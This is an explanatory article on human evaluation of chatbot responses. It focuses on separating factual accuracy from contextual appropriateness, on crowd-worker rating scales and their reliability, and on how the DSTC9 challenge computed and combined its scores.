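# Human rating of chatbot responses: factual accuracy, contextual appropriateness and the reliability of crowd-worker scales

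## What raters are asked to judge

Human raters read a chatbot's responses and score them, usually with a whole number from one to five. Researchers use the scores to compare systems and to check cheaper automatic measures. Most raters are crowd workers, people recruited and paid per task through an online platform.

The method is harder to apply when a chatbot answers from documents. A booking assistant works from a database of rooms, dates and prices, but guests also ask where to park, whether they can bring a dog and how to cancel, and the database often has no field for that. In *Beyond Domain APIs*, Kim, Eric and colleagues (2020) collected such questions by having crowd workers add 9,072 question-and-answer pairs to existing booking conversations. Each pair links to snippets from a pool of 938 taken from FAQ web pages. A snippet for the Gonville Hotel reads "Parking costs GBP 14 per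 day." A chatbot that answers from it has to get the price right and sound like a participant in the conversation, and it can do either without the other.

### One question, four answers

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for a hotel in Boston, gets a suggestion, and then asks what parking costs there. The hotel's FAQ page gives the price as $25 per day. Here are four possible responses.

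| | Follows naturally | Does not follow naturally |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the FAQ | "Parking there is $25 per day. Shall I book the room?" | "Hello! Which city are you visiting? Parking costs $25 per day." |
| Contradicts the FAQ | "Parking there is $15 per day. Shall I book the room?" | "Hello! Which city are you visiting? Parking costs $15 per day." |

The clumsy answer with the right price deserves a 5 for content and a 1 for manner, while the smooth answer with the wrong price deserves a 1 for content and a 5 for manner. A rater who has to give one overall score and weighs content and manner equally gives both answers a 3, although the clumsy one merely irritates the user and the smooth one leaves them with a bill $10 a day higher than they expected. The developer also has different problems to fix, a failure to follow the conversation in the clumsy answer and a factual error in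 the smooth one.

Adding raters does not help much. A rater who counts content double gives the clumsy answer (2 × 5 + 1) / 3 = 3.7 and the smooth one (2 × 1 + 5) / 3 = 2.3. A rater who counts manner double gives the reverse. Their average is again 3 for both answers, and their disagreement looks like carelessness even though each applied a rule consistently.

Two separate scores avoid this. In a second paper on the same problem, also titled *Beyond Domain APIs*, Kim, Eric and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers score accuracy in one task and appropriateness in another. The paper reports a track of the Dialog System Technology Challenge, a research competition.

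### The terms

The *dialogue context* consists of the conversation turns before the response. It determines what would sound natural and often which document applies. In an example conversation from the 2020 dataset, a user asks about bringing a dog first on a train and then to a hotel. The train operator allows dogs up to 20 pounds, the Gonville Hotel allows them but may charge, and the Lensfield Hotel does not allow them. The user's question barely changes, so only the earlier turns show which rule applies.

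*Reference knowledge* is the document or snippet against which a rater checks the response's factual content, here the line about $25. *Accuracy* is how well the response agrees with that document. *Appropriateness* is how naturally the response follows from the dialogue context, whatever its factual content. *Evaluation of Response Generation Models* (Mousavi, Roccabruna and colleagues, 2022) gives raters a similar definition, in which an appropriate response makes sense and could naturally continue the dialogue on the screen. The names of other qualities are less settled. For example, the same protocol uses "correct" for a quality that covers grammar, repetition and spelling but not factual accuracy. A reader comparing two studies therefore has to compare the questions raters were asked, because the labels may be misleading.

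A *reference response* is one that a person wrote for the same turn, and evaluators often mix it in with the systems' responses. In the 2021 challenge, the reference responses averaged 4.59 for accuracy and 4.45 for appropriateness, while the winning system averaged 4.39 on both. Since even careful human writing averaged below 5, the reference scores are a more useful comparison for a system than the top of the scale.

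Real systems produce the mixed cases in the table. In 2020, Kim and colleagues tested a simple method that copied its answer from the correct snippet. When asked whether a guest could smoke at a hotel called Allenbell, it returned "Allenbell is a non-smoking establishment." Such a response can hardly contradict its source, but it sounds stiff. When crowd workers chose the more appropriate of two responses, they preferred the human-written one in 59% of cases and the copied one in 34%, so the stiffness often counted against the method, but not always. GPT-2, a small language model of that period, sounded more natural but got facts wrong when it had to answer without the snippet. Asked about a restaurant that accepts MasterCard and Visa above a $20 minimum, it replied that all major credit cards were fine and offered to make a reservation.

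### Agreement with a document is not truth

Suppose the Boston hotel raised its parking charge to $30 last month and nobody updated the FAQ page. A rater would still give the answer "$25" full marks for accuracy, although it is now false. If a chatbot found the new price and correctly answered "$30", the rater would give it a 1. Neither rating would be a mistake, because the rater's task is to compare the response with the page.

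Some raters are asked to judge *attribution*, a close relative of accuracy that concerns whether a response represents its source faithfully. Under the guidelines in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), raters disregard whether the source is correct or trustworthy and leave that to a separate task. This is sensible, because anyone can check a hotel price against a line of text in a few seconds, but checking whether the price is correct means telephoning the hotel. Raters also disregard whether the response addresses the user's question.

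An answer can agree with its sources and still be false. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) lists correctly citing a document that contains false information as one way an answer can be wrong. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) describes the reverse, an answer that may well be true but that the references do not support. A student asks which documents a country requires, the references name two, and the answer adds a plausible third.

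A system that keeps several versions of a fact may retrieve an outdated one. *StaleBench* (2026) examines chatbot memories that hold, for instance, an older statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a newer one that he rides for TotalEnergies. Both match the question "which team does Sagan ride for now?" about equally well, and across a set of real facts, similarity search returned the outdated version 53% of the time. If an evaluator gives raters the outdated version as reference knowledge, chatbots will earn higher accuracy scores for outdated answers, so the document's date is worth reporting next to the score.

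*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that "ground truth", the true value a rating is meant to capture, may be unknown or contested, and that researchers usually work with a stand-in, such as an expert's label. Reference knowledge is one such stand-in, and any flaws in it carry over to the accuracy score.

### Crowd workers and the five-point rating

Crowd work breaks a large manual job into small tasks, which Amazon calls microtasks, and distributes them over the internet. Amazon's marketplace, Mechanical Turk, appears throughout the research literature, but it closed permanently on September 30, 2026. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an article in the magazine In These Times, Krista Pawloski, who worked on Mechanical Turk from 2008, names Prolific and Appen among the competitors that had been taking its market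 share. Pawloski also recalls that clients often paid far below the minimum wage and could refuse payment without consequences.

Mousavi and colleagues recruited native Italian speakers on Prolific and gave each a batch of ten or eleven dialogues, with several candidate responses to judge for every dialogue. They paid £4.67 for an expected 35 minutes of work, or £8 an hour. The batches took 45 minutes on average, so the actual rate was about £6.20 an hour.

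A worker typically gives a *five-point rating*, a single score from 1 to 5. The points are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced, so a rater may see a bigger difference between 1 and 2 than between 3 and 4. Researchers commonly call such a rating a Likert scale. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales, more than used any other method.

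Strictly speaking, a Likert scale consists of several related statements, or *items*. The respondent marks a degree of agreement with each, and the researcher adds up the marks. The psychologist Rensis Likert devised the method in 1932 to measure attitudes. *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a scale for trust in robots whose items include "Most robots make poor teammates" and "Most robots are pleasant towards people." By this definition, most single ratings are not Likert scales, because a question with five response options is still only one item. The looser usage is common, though, and Mousavi and colleagues apply the name to a choice between yes, no and "I don't know".

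A true Likert scale for appropriateness might ask for agreement, from 1 to 5, with four statements:

- The response addresses what the user just asked.
- The response fits the earlier turns.
- The response asks about something the user has already settled.
- A competent hotel clerk could say this here.

For the clumsy answer, which gives the parking price but asks which city the user is visiting, a rater might mark 4, 1, 5 and 2. The third statement is a criticism, so its mark is reversed (6 − 5 = 1). The total is 4 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 8, on a scale from 4 to 20. The separate marks also show where the answer fails, which a single rating of 2 out of 5 would not.

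Using several items also reduces error. If a rater's mark on each item has a typical random error of 0.8 of a point, and these errors are independent, the average of four items has a typical error of 0.8 / √4 = 0.4. Averaging does not remove errors that the items share, so if a rater marks all four down because they dislike chatbots, the average will be too low as well.

Whether the extra items are worth the workers' time depends on the quality being rated. Schrum and colleagues found support in the literature for using a single item when the object is concrete and simple, and at least four when it is abstract. Agreement on one parking price is very concrete. The case for several items is stronger for appropriateness, which is more abstract, though the 2021 challenge used one rating for each quality.

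### Consistent ratings of the wrong thing

Ratings must be both reliable and valid. *Reliability* is whether a measurement can be repeated. For a set of ratings, it is the share of variation that reflects differences between the responses rather than differences between raters or noise. *Validity* is whether the ratings measure the quality they are named after.

Suppose three raters score the four parking answers for accuracy, but hurry, and let the pleasantness of the wording guide them.

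| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, $25 (right) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Clumsy, $25 (right) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Smooth, $15 (wrong) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |
| Clumsy, $15 (wrong) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |

The raters hardly differ. Differences between the four responses account for 94% of the variation in the twelve ratings (33.7 of the 35.7 in squared deviations around the overall mean of 3.17), so by this measure the ratings are highly reliable. But the "accuracy" ratings almost entirely reflect how smoothly the answers are written. The two smooth answers average 4.83 and the two clumsy ones 1.50, while the two with the right price average 3.33 and the two with the wrong price 3.00.

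Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, review evidence from psychology that people more readily judge a statement true when it is easy to process. They treat this as a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of separate qualities. In a sample of 19 papers from leading medical journals, they found nine that used Likert ratings to assess factual correctness and completeness, the kind of judgment that fluent wording can distort.

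Researchers most often report agreement between raters, but this statistic cannot detect a misreading that the raters share. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most calculated agreement and tried to make it high, though several said that high agreement does not imply correctness. They pursued high agreement partly because outsiders expect it.

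Agreement between raters also does not show whether one rater would give the same score twice. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval, and they note that ratings in the middle of a scale are less stable than those at the ends. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, report whether raters repeat their own judgments.

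### Why people still do the rating

Older automatic metrics count the words a response shares with a reference response. If the reference is the first answer in the table, "Parking there is $25 per day. Shall I book the room?", the smooth answer with the wrong price shares 10 of its 11 words, or 91%. A good answer with different wording, "They charge guests $25 a day to leave a car. Want me to reserve it?", shares only "$25" and "day", 2 of its 15 words, or 13%. The metric measures resemblance to one person's phrasing, and it gives the price, the one word that matters to the user, the same weight as "the".

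In the 2021 challenge, Kim and colleagues compared how raters and automatic measures ranked the twelve finalists. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, BLEU-1, which measures the single words a response shares with a reference response, reached 0.65. A measure of how often a system picked the right snippet reached 0.86, even though it ignores the response's wording. Twelve systems are too few for the exact figures to be reliable, but word overlap was clearly an imperfect substitute for the raters.

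The newer alternative is to have a language model do the scoring. Model judges are much more flexible than word counts, but researchers still need human ratings to check whether a judge can be trusted. *FATE-5* (2026), a study of chatbots with assigned personalities, is a typical example. About twenty crowd workers rated each sampled dialogue on the same two criteria as the model judges. Individual workers agreed only moderately, but their averages were stable. Because human and model scores for naturalness matched closely, the study used model judges alone on the systems that no person had rated.

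Such a comparison needs enough human raters. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) finds that a single person's rating of a recommendation dialogue may be too unreliable to use alone, particularly for social qualities. It also criticizes benchmarks that test model judges against one person's score as if that score were the truth.

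## Showing different material to different raters

Separate scores for accuracy and appropriateness are of little use if a rater's judgment of one affects their judgment of the other. The organizers of the 2021 challenge (DSTC9, the ninth in its series) tried to prevent this by showing raters the reference snippet in only one of the two rating tasks, the one for accuracy.

An automatic filter came before the ratings, and Kim and colleagues later combined the ratings with a measure of something no rater had judged. Some of the differences in the official ranking come from these other stages.

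### Choosing the finalists

A competing system had to detect which user turns called for an answer from the documents, select the right snippet, and write a response. Of the 4,181 cases in the test data, 1,981 needed a snippet. The organizers assumed an ordinary booking system would handle the rest.

Twenty-four teams submitted 105 entries, each with up to 1,981 responses. Having three workers rate every response in both tasks would have taken up to about 1.25 million ratings, so the organizers first narrowed the field using fourteen automatic measures: three of detection, three of selection and eight of wording. They ranked the entries on each measure and scored each entry by its average of 1/rank, so a first place counted as 1, a second as 0.5 and a tenth as 0.1. Raters then judged the best entry from each of the top twelve teams.

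This formula favors entries that excel at one thing. An entry that came first on one measure and 50th on the other thirteen would score (1 + 13/50) / 14 = 0.09, while one that came 20th on all fourteen would score 0.05. The formula also gives more than half of the weight to the eight wording measures, which all count overlap with the reference response. Team 21 narrowly beat team 6 to the last spot in the final. Team 6 had better official scores for detection (0.984 against 0.940) and for selecting the right snippet (0.849 against 0.827), but team 21 was ahead on all eight overlap measures. Raters might well have preferred team 6, because the selection score predicted their ranking of the finalists better than overlap did.

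A filter can put good systems in the wrong order without doing harm, as long as they all get through. It did not hurt the finalist described in *Learning to Retrieve Entity-Aware Knowledge and Generate Responses with Copy Mechanism* (2020), which came second on the automatic measures and fourth with the raters. But raters may never see a good system with unusual wording. This risk is real, because the winner of the 2022 round had only middling scores on word overlap, according to Kim, Liu and colleagues (2022) in *Knowledge-grounded Task-oriented Dialogue Modeling on Spoken Conversations Track at DSTC10*.

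Replacing word counts with simulated users does not necessarily help. The eighth challenge used simulated users to filter its entries. *Overview of the Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (Kim, Galley and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best system in simulation completed 88.8% of its tasks there but 65.8% with real people. Another system completed 79.4% in simulation but outperformed the first with people, at 68.3%.

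### What the raters saw

Thulke, Daheim and colleagues (2023), who had competed in the challenge, report in *Task-oriented Document-Grounded Dialog Systems by HLTPR@RWTH for DSTC9 and DSTC10* that the two screens shown to raters differed in one item and in the question asked.

| | Accuracy task | Appropriateness task |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Shown | Shown |
| Response | Shown | Shown |
| Reference snippet | Shown | Hidden |
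| Question, from 1 to 5 | How accurate is the response, given the snippet? | How naturally does it connect to the conversation? |

The organizers hid the snippet from appropriateness raters so that a response's correctness would not influence them. A rater who saw the FAQ snippet saying that the invented hotel charges $25 a day for parking would find it hard to give a fluent answer of "$15" full marks, even for appropriateness. Without the snippet, "$15" and "$25" look equally plausible, and both fluent answers should get a 5.

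Raters can still infer the hidden fact. If one screen lists several systems' answers to the same question, and five give the price as $25 while one gives it as $15, the rater can guess which is wrong. Showing one response at a time would prevent this, but it would also remove the comparison that helps raters use the scale consistently. Raters can also draw on their own knowledge, for example to doubt a parking charge of $1,500 without seeing the FAQ page.

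The accuracy task has no matching safeguard, because raters in DSTC9 had the conversation as well as the snippet. Hiding the conversation would stop them from marking down a correct answer for greeting the user twice or ignoring an earlier turn. Kim and colleagues mention only a snippet and a pair of responses when they describe the accuracy task in their 2020 study, which introduced the split. Thulke and colleagues point out that showing the conversation makes the DSTC9 accuracy score ambiguous, since a rater may have judged only whether the response agreed with the snippet or may also have asked whether it answered the user.

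However, there is a good reason to show raters at least the user's question. One of the 2020 systems, responding about a restaurant whose snippet reads "Only street parking is available," replied "Yes it does" and offered to make reservations. A rater who has not seen the question cannot tell what the "yes" affirms. Showing the last question and hiding the earlier turns would be a reasonable compromise.

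Responses are easiest to check when they draw on little source material. Each DSTC9 question had exactly one relevant snippet, so it fitted on the screen. *What do others think?* (Zhao, Gella and colleagues, 2023) introduced a task based on customer reviews, where a response has to draw on almost four review sentences on average, and these may disagree.

Other studies give appropriateness raters more information. *DeepCopy* (2019) tested chatbots that play a person with a given set of facts, and its raters saw those facts next to the conversation when they scored appropriateness from 1 to 5. A rater who sees that the person is a vegetarian may well call a response about a favorite steakhouse inappropriate, though it would otherwise be ordinary small talk. Human-written responses averaged 4.4 in that study and 4.45 in DSTC9, but the similarity means little because the raters were judging different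 things under the name "appropriateness".

Hiding the snippet works only if the worker has not already seen it. A worker who rates a response for accuracy, and an hour later meets it again in the appropriateness task, may remember the price in the snippet. Kim and colleagues specify three workers for each response in each task, but not whether the same person could do both. It is safest to recruit a separate group for each task, or at least to keep any worker from seeing the same conversation twice. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), which compares judgments of chatbot answers with and without added context, offers a useful model. It randomly assigned each rater both the questions and the version of the screen, and each rater judged at most three examples.

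### How the official scores were calculated

When workers in the 2020 study compared pairs of responses for accuracy, 60% to 72% of the comparisons ended in a tie. A tie could mean that both responses were right or that both were wrong, and ratings from 1 to 5 can distinguish these cases. DSTC9 averaged the three workers' ratings, so a response rated 5, 4 and 4 for accuracy scored 4.33.

The official figure for a system is not simply the mean of these scores over its responses, because the organizers also took account of detection. They used three standard quantities:

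- *Precision* (P) is the share of the turns a system flagged that really needed a snippet.
- *Recall* (R) is the share of the turns needing a snippet that the system flagged.
- The *F-measure* (F) combines them as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.

Let m be the mean rating of a system's responses on the turns it detected correctly. The organizers added up the ratings on those turns and divided the sum by the number of turns the system had flagged, which gives m × P. They also divided it by the number of turns that needed a snippet, which gives m × R. Then they combined the two results in the same way as precision and recall:

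2 × (m × P) × (m × R) / (m × P + m × R) = m × 2PR / (P + R) = m × F

The official score is the mean rating multiplied by the F-measure. For example, if 100 turns need a snippet and a system flags 80 of them and nothing else, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its F-measure is 0.889. If its responses have a mean rating of 4.5, its official score is 4.5 × 0.889 = 4.0. Raters did not score the 20 missed turns because the system gave no responses to them.

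The formula can lower a system's score for answering more turns. If this system had also answered the other 20 turns, but so badly that each response got a 1, its F-measure would have risen to 1, but its mean rating and official score would both have been 3.8, which is lower than its actual official score. Answering one more such turn raises the score only if the response is rated above half the current score, or about 2.2 for most finalists. A team that could spot its worst answers in advance would have scored higher by leaving them out, although the user would then have been passed to a booking system that could not answer either.

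### What remains without the detection score

Dividing a team's appropriateness score by its published F-measure gives its score on the responses that raters judged. On those responses, team 21, which finished last, scored 4.1560 / 0.9396 = 4.42, slightly higher than team 3, which finished second and scored 4.3634 / 0.9911 = 4.40.

The same calculation for the average of accuracy and appropriateness rearranges most of the ranking.

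| Team | Official average | Official rank | F-measure | Average divided by F | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.392 | 1 | 0.989 | 4.443 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.356 | 2 | 0.991 | 4.395 | 9 |
| 10 | 4.337 | 3 | 0.973 | 4.459 | 2 |
| 15 | 4.327 | 4 | 0.980 | 4.414 | 6 |
| 17 | 4.322 | 5 | 0.984 | 4.393 | 10 |
| 7 | 4.315 | 6 | 0.970 | 4.447 | 4 |
| 18 | 4.308 | 7 | 0.964 | 4.472 | 1 |
| 13 | 4.306 | 8 | 0.982 | 4.385 | 11 |
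| 23 | 4.287 | 9 | 0.962 | 4.458 | 3 |
| 11 | 4.267 | 10 | 0.968 | 4.410 | 7 |
| 20 | 4.238 | 11 | 0.971 | 4.365 | 12 |
| 21 | 4.131 | 12 | 0.940 | 4.397 | 8 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table shrinks from 0.26 to 0.11 points, which means the raters found the finalists' responses much more alike than the official scores indicate.

Removing the detection penalty also narrows the gap with human writing. It raises the winner's appropriateness score from 4.39 to 4.44, compared with 4.45 for the human reference responses. The human score presumably includes no such penalty, because writing the reference responses required no detection.

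The new ranking is no fairer to the teams, because each team's mean covers a different set of turns. Team 3's recall of 0.986 corresponds to about 1,953 turns and team 21's recall of 0.892 to about 1,767. Team 21 may have missed turns where the user's question was vague or hard to recognize, and such turns are probably harder to answer well. If team 3 detected every turn that team 21 did plus another 186, and its appropriateness on those 186 averaged less than about 4.2, then team 3 was ahead after all on the turns that both teams answered. Settling this requires the ratings of individual responses, so that each pair of teams can be compared on the turns they share.

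Multiplying by the F-measure is also a defensible way to rank whole systems, because a user whose parking question goes unrecognized gets no useful answer, however well the system writes. But the product appears in the results as "accuracy" and "appropriateness", so readers will take it for the raters' opinion. Publishing m and F side by side would let readers multiply them if they wish.

The weighting also affects what the challenge can show about automatic measures. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between the finalists' ranking on detection and their ranking on the averaged human scores. But those human scores include the F-measure as a factor. The mean ratings are so close together that fairly small differences in F are enough to move a team several places, which builds in some positive correlation.

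Dividing F out of the human scores lowers the correlation from 0.77 to −0.38, so the reported 0.77 is no evidence that raters prefer the responses of systems with better detection. The negative correlation does not prove that good detection leads to worse responses, because a correlation of this size can easily arise by chance with twelve teams, and teams that missed the hardest turns may have had an easier set to answer.

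The result for selection is more robust. The official selection score also contains the F-measure, so a fair check has to remove it from both sides of the correlation. With it removed, the correlation between picking the right snippet first and the mean human rating is still 0.86, the same as the published figure. Systems that found the right document tended to write responses that people rated higher.

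### Averaging accuracy and appropriateness

The official ranking used the plain average of the two scores. The choice of equal weights did not affect first place, since team 19 led on both scores, but it did affect lower places. Team 13 was third for accuracy and eleventh for appropriateness, and finished eighth. Team 3 was fifth for accuracy and second for appropriateness, and finished second. Team 15, which was second for accuracy, would have overtaken team 3 only if accuracy had counted for about 74% of the total. The gaps are small enough that some may be due to chance.

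If the two scores are weighted equally, a point of accuracy counts the same as a point of appropriateness, so the clumsy answer with the right parking price again ties with the smooth answer that gets the price wrong. The combined score then does not show the distinction that the evaluator paid two sets of workers to make.

The same thing can happen to whole systems. In an invented example, system A writes perfectly but gets one price in ten completely wrong, while system B is always right but writes a little stiffly.

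| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a wrong price | 10 in 100 | 0 in 100 |
| Accuracy | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Appropriateness | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Average | 4.8 | 4.7 |

System A wins, and a hotel that installed it would be arguing with a tenth of the guests who asked about parking.

The simplest remedy is to report both scores and let readers weigh them, as DSTC9 did alongside its ranking. Some systems improve on one quality but get worse on another. In *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model* (2017), crowd workers compared pairs of responses and judged one system significantly more informative than the baseline but significantly less appropriate. Averaging the two scores could have hidden both differences. Separate scores also help when checking automatic measures. Thulke and colleagues found that, among the DSTC9 finalists, word overlap between a response and its source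 document correlated at 0.80 with accuracy but only 0.33 with appropriateness.

Average scores for accuracy and appropriateness don't show how the two scores combine within single responses. Suppose half of one system's responses score 5 on both qualities and the other half score 1 on both. In a second system, half the responses score 5 for accuracy and 1 for appropriateness, and the other half score the reverse. Both systems average 3 on each quality, but the first gives a fully satisfactory answer half of the time and the second never does. An evaluator who has both ratings for every response can count the responses that do well on both.

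Multiplying the two ratings of each response has a similar effect. *Generating Dialogue Responses from a Semantic Latent Space* (2020) did this with informativeness and relevance, each rated from 0 to 3, on the grounds that a good response needs both. A zero on either quality makes the product zero. On a five-point scale, a response with two 3s would get 9 and one with a 5 and a 1 would get 5, although their averages are equal. But multiplication, like averaging, gives both ratings equal weight. The smooth wrong answer and the clumsy right one both get 5, so this method does not put accuracy first.

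Setting a minimum accuracy score for each response can put system B ahead. The evaluator might give an overall score of 1 to any response that scores below 4 for accuracy, however well it reads, and average the two scores for the rest. System A then gets (90 × 5 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 4.6, below system B's 4.7. If the minimum applied only to a system's mean accuracy, system A would pass with 4.6 and keep its lead.

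The drawback is that single ratings near the minimum become very important. A response with three 4s for accuracy and a 5 for appropriateness gets 4.5 under this rule. If one of the three accuracy raters gives a 3 instead, mean accuracy drops to 3.67 and the response falls to 1, whereas the plain average would have dropped by only 0.17. The rule also penalizes an answer that leaves out a minor condition as heavily as one that invents a price. A less strict version keeps the two scores as they are and adds a third figure, the share of responses that reach the minimum. In either version, the evaluator should fix the minimum before looking at the results, because these finalists are so close that moving it slightly could change their order.

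## Judging accuracy: what the rater checks against

People who have nothing to check a chatbot against may not notice that it is misinforming them. In *WikiChat*, Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked 40 people to chat about a recent topic of their choice and rate each response from 1 to 5. Some talked to the language model GPT-4, which answered from memory, and others to WikiChat, which looks up facts in Wikipedia. A later check found support for 42.9% of GPT-4's claims and 97.9% of WikiChat's, yet the average user ratings were 3.4 and 3.8. Users were rating the responses overall, not their accuracy, but they missed many plausible errors in some of the GPT-4 conversations they praised.

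Accuracy raters need evidence. The designer has to choose its source, whether the rater judges a whole response or one claim at a time, and which labels to offer.

### Where the evidence comes from

The DSTC9 organizers gave raters the snippet that correctly answered the user's question. This takes little work, and every rater checks against the same text, but it can be unfair to the chatbot. If the chatbot adds that the garage closes at midnight, which it found on another page of the hotel's website, the rater can't confirm this from the snippet.

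The evaluator can instead supply the source that the chatbot used. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* defines the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) framework, in which a system must provide a source with its response. The rater puts "according to the document" in front of the response and decides whether the resulting sentence is accurate.

These two kinds of evidence can give opposite results. Suppose the chatbot finds last year's FAQ page, which gives the price of parking as $20, and tells the user "$20". The answer agrees with the page the chatbot used but contradicts the current one. Checking against the page it used tests only how well the chatbot reports what it found, while checking against the current page also tests how well it searches. An evaluator who does both can tell whether the searching or the reporting needs to be fixed.

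Nobody can prepare a snippet for every question that a general chatbot might get, so Semnani and colleagues searched for evidence afterwards and showed raters five Wikipedia passages for each claim. The rating then depends on which passages the search finds. For example, the researchers wrote a test claim for WikiChat's own fact-checking step that Mauna Loa's last eruption started on March 25, 1984. One article describes an eruption that began on that date, and another describes a later one in 2022. A rater who received only the first article could easily accept the claim.

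When raters decided that the passages did not contain enough information, the researchers searched the rest of Wikipedia themselves. This second check finds evidence that the original search missed, but it does not catch claims that raters wrongly accepted.

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had raters do their own searches to check responses from the Google chatbot of that name. Raters first decided whether the conversation was understandable and whether the response contained any factual claims. If it did, they had to verify "each and every factual claim" with a search tool and answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the response was correct. The answer was "no" if any claim went against the general consensus in the search results or if a link did not open.

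Raters who do their own searches can check facts that no snippet contains, and they may notice that a page is out of date. But two raters may find different pages, and the same search may return different results a month later. The evaluator should store the address and date of each page a rater relied on, in order to trace disagreements. Letting raters search also changes what the score measures. Thoppilan and colleagues call their score groundedness, or support from known sources, but their raters answered a question about correctness, which is closer to truth than to accuracy in the sense of agreement with reference knowledge.

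The LaMDA raters also had a separate sheet for sensibleness, a quality close to appropriateness. Its instructions were to use common sense and to reject a response if anything seemed "confusing, illogical, out of context, or factually wrong". They did not include searching, so the result depended on what each rater knew. In one conversation, LaMDA drafted a response claiming that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró. Miró was active until the late 1960s, and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. An art historian following the sheet would reject this response, while most other people would accept it.

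In LaMDA's training data, a response that failed on sensibleness also automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting, so one factual error could lower all three scores if enough raters noticed it. Deleting "factually wrong" from the raters' sheet would have removed most of this overlap.

Experts can sometimes judge accuracy without a reference document. In *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?*, Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi (2024) studied a chatbot that drafts answers from the help documents of AFAS, a Dutch software company. The company's support staff used their own knowledge of the product to rate its answers from 1 (very untrue) to 5 (very true). Such raters can catch an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated help page. But their score alone does not show whether the error came from the page or the chatbot. Evaluators are also unlikely to find people with this knowledge on a crowd-work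 platform.

### A whole response or a single claim

AIS raters give one answer for the whole response, and any unsupported detail makes it a "no". *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* gives the example of a response that names six basketball players as four-time winners of an award. According to the document, two of them did win it four times, but the other four won it three times. The response is therefore rated "no", as it would be if all six were wrong.

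Rating claims separately preserves the difference. Semnani and colleagues used GPT-4 to split each response into short, self-contained claims. Three workers then labeled each claim, and the majority decided. The answer about the six players would score two out of six by this method.

Scoring chatbots by claim and by response can give different results, because some chatbots make more claims per response than others. In simulated conversations, WikiChat made 3.6 claims per response, and the evidence supported 97.3% of them. Atlas, an older model that also retrieved its facts, made 1.4 claims per response, with 88.8% supported. If errors occur independently and every response has the average number of claims, the share of responses without any error is about 0.973^3.6 = 91% for WikiChat and 0.888^1.4 = 85% for Atlas. WikiChat's lead is therefore 8.5 points when scored by claim, but about 6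 when scored by response. A chatbot that made ten claims per response, with 97% supported, would score higher than Atlas by claim but lower by response, since only 0.97^10 = 74% of its responses would be error-free.

Splitting also loses the connections between claims. Suppose an FAQ page says that parking costs $25 and, elsewhere, that the garage is often full. The response "Parking costs $25 because the garage is often full" splits into two supported claims, so the raters never check the "because". For this reason, the AIS researchers had raters judge each summary as a whole. The splitter can also drop a claim, and a false claim that the raters never see cannot lower the score. An evaluator who uses a splitter should compare a sample of its output with the original responses.

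The LaMDA raters checked every claim but recorded only one answer per response. This takes most of the work of rating each claim separately, but the result doesn't show which claim failed. Raters could highlight that claim with little extra work.

### Five points or three labels

On a five-point accuracy scale, a 3 is ambiguous. One rater may give it to a response with the right price and the wrong opening hours, while another may give it to a response whose price does not appear in the snippet. The labels "supported", "contradicted" and "cannot tell" distinguish these cases, especially when the rater labels each claim separately.

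Raters may seldom use the middle of the scale. The AFAS staff gave 233 ratings in the two sets that Lassche and colleagues collected, and 177 of them (76%) were either 1 or 5. This suggests that people often treat accuracy as a yes-or-no question. However, the staff chose which answers to rate and may have preferred clear cases, so the true share of 1s and 5s could be lower.

Three labels are most useful if the evaluator reports all three. Suppose that two chatbots each make 100 claims.

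| | Supported | Contradicted | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Chatbot B | 80 | 5 | 15 |

Chatbots A and B both have 80% of their claims supported, but A often misreports its documents, while B tends to add things that its documents do not mention. Some of B's additions may be true.

The third label should describe the evidence, not the rater's state of mind. LaMDA's "not sure" covered both claims that nobody could verify and claims on which sources disagreed, and a rater who found the question hard might have chosen it too. "The page does not say" is clearer. The evaluator also needs a rule for when three raters choose three different labels, such as having a fourth rater decide.

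### When the sources disagree

Zhao and colleagues' customer-review task often has no single correct answer. If three guests praise a hotel's view and one complains about it, an accurate response has to report that balance.

The workers who judged accuracy first labeled each review as positive, negative or neutral. They then chose one of five descriptions of the reviews as a whole, ranging from all positive to all negative, with an even split in the middle. Finally, they scored each response from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the reviews' overall sentiment.

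Labeling the reviews makes workers read all of them and form their own view before scoring. It also helps the evaluator find where a worker made a mistake. For example, five guests complained about the water pressure at a hotel called Cityroomz, but GPT-2 responded that reviews were mixed and that some guests found the pressure very good. A worker who labels all five reviews negative and still gives this response a 5 has made a mistake in scoring, while one who labels two of them positive has misread the reviews.

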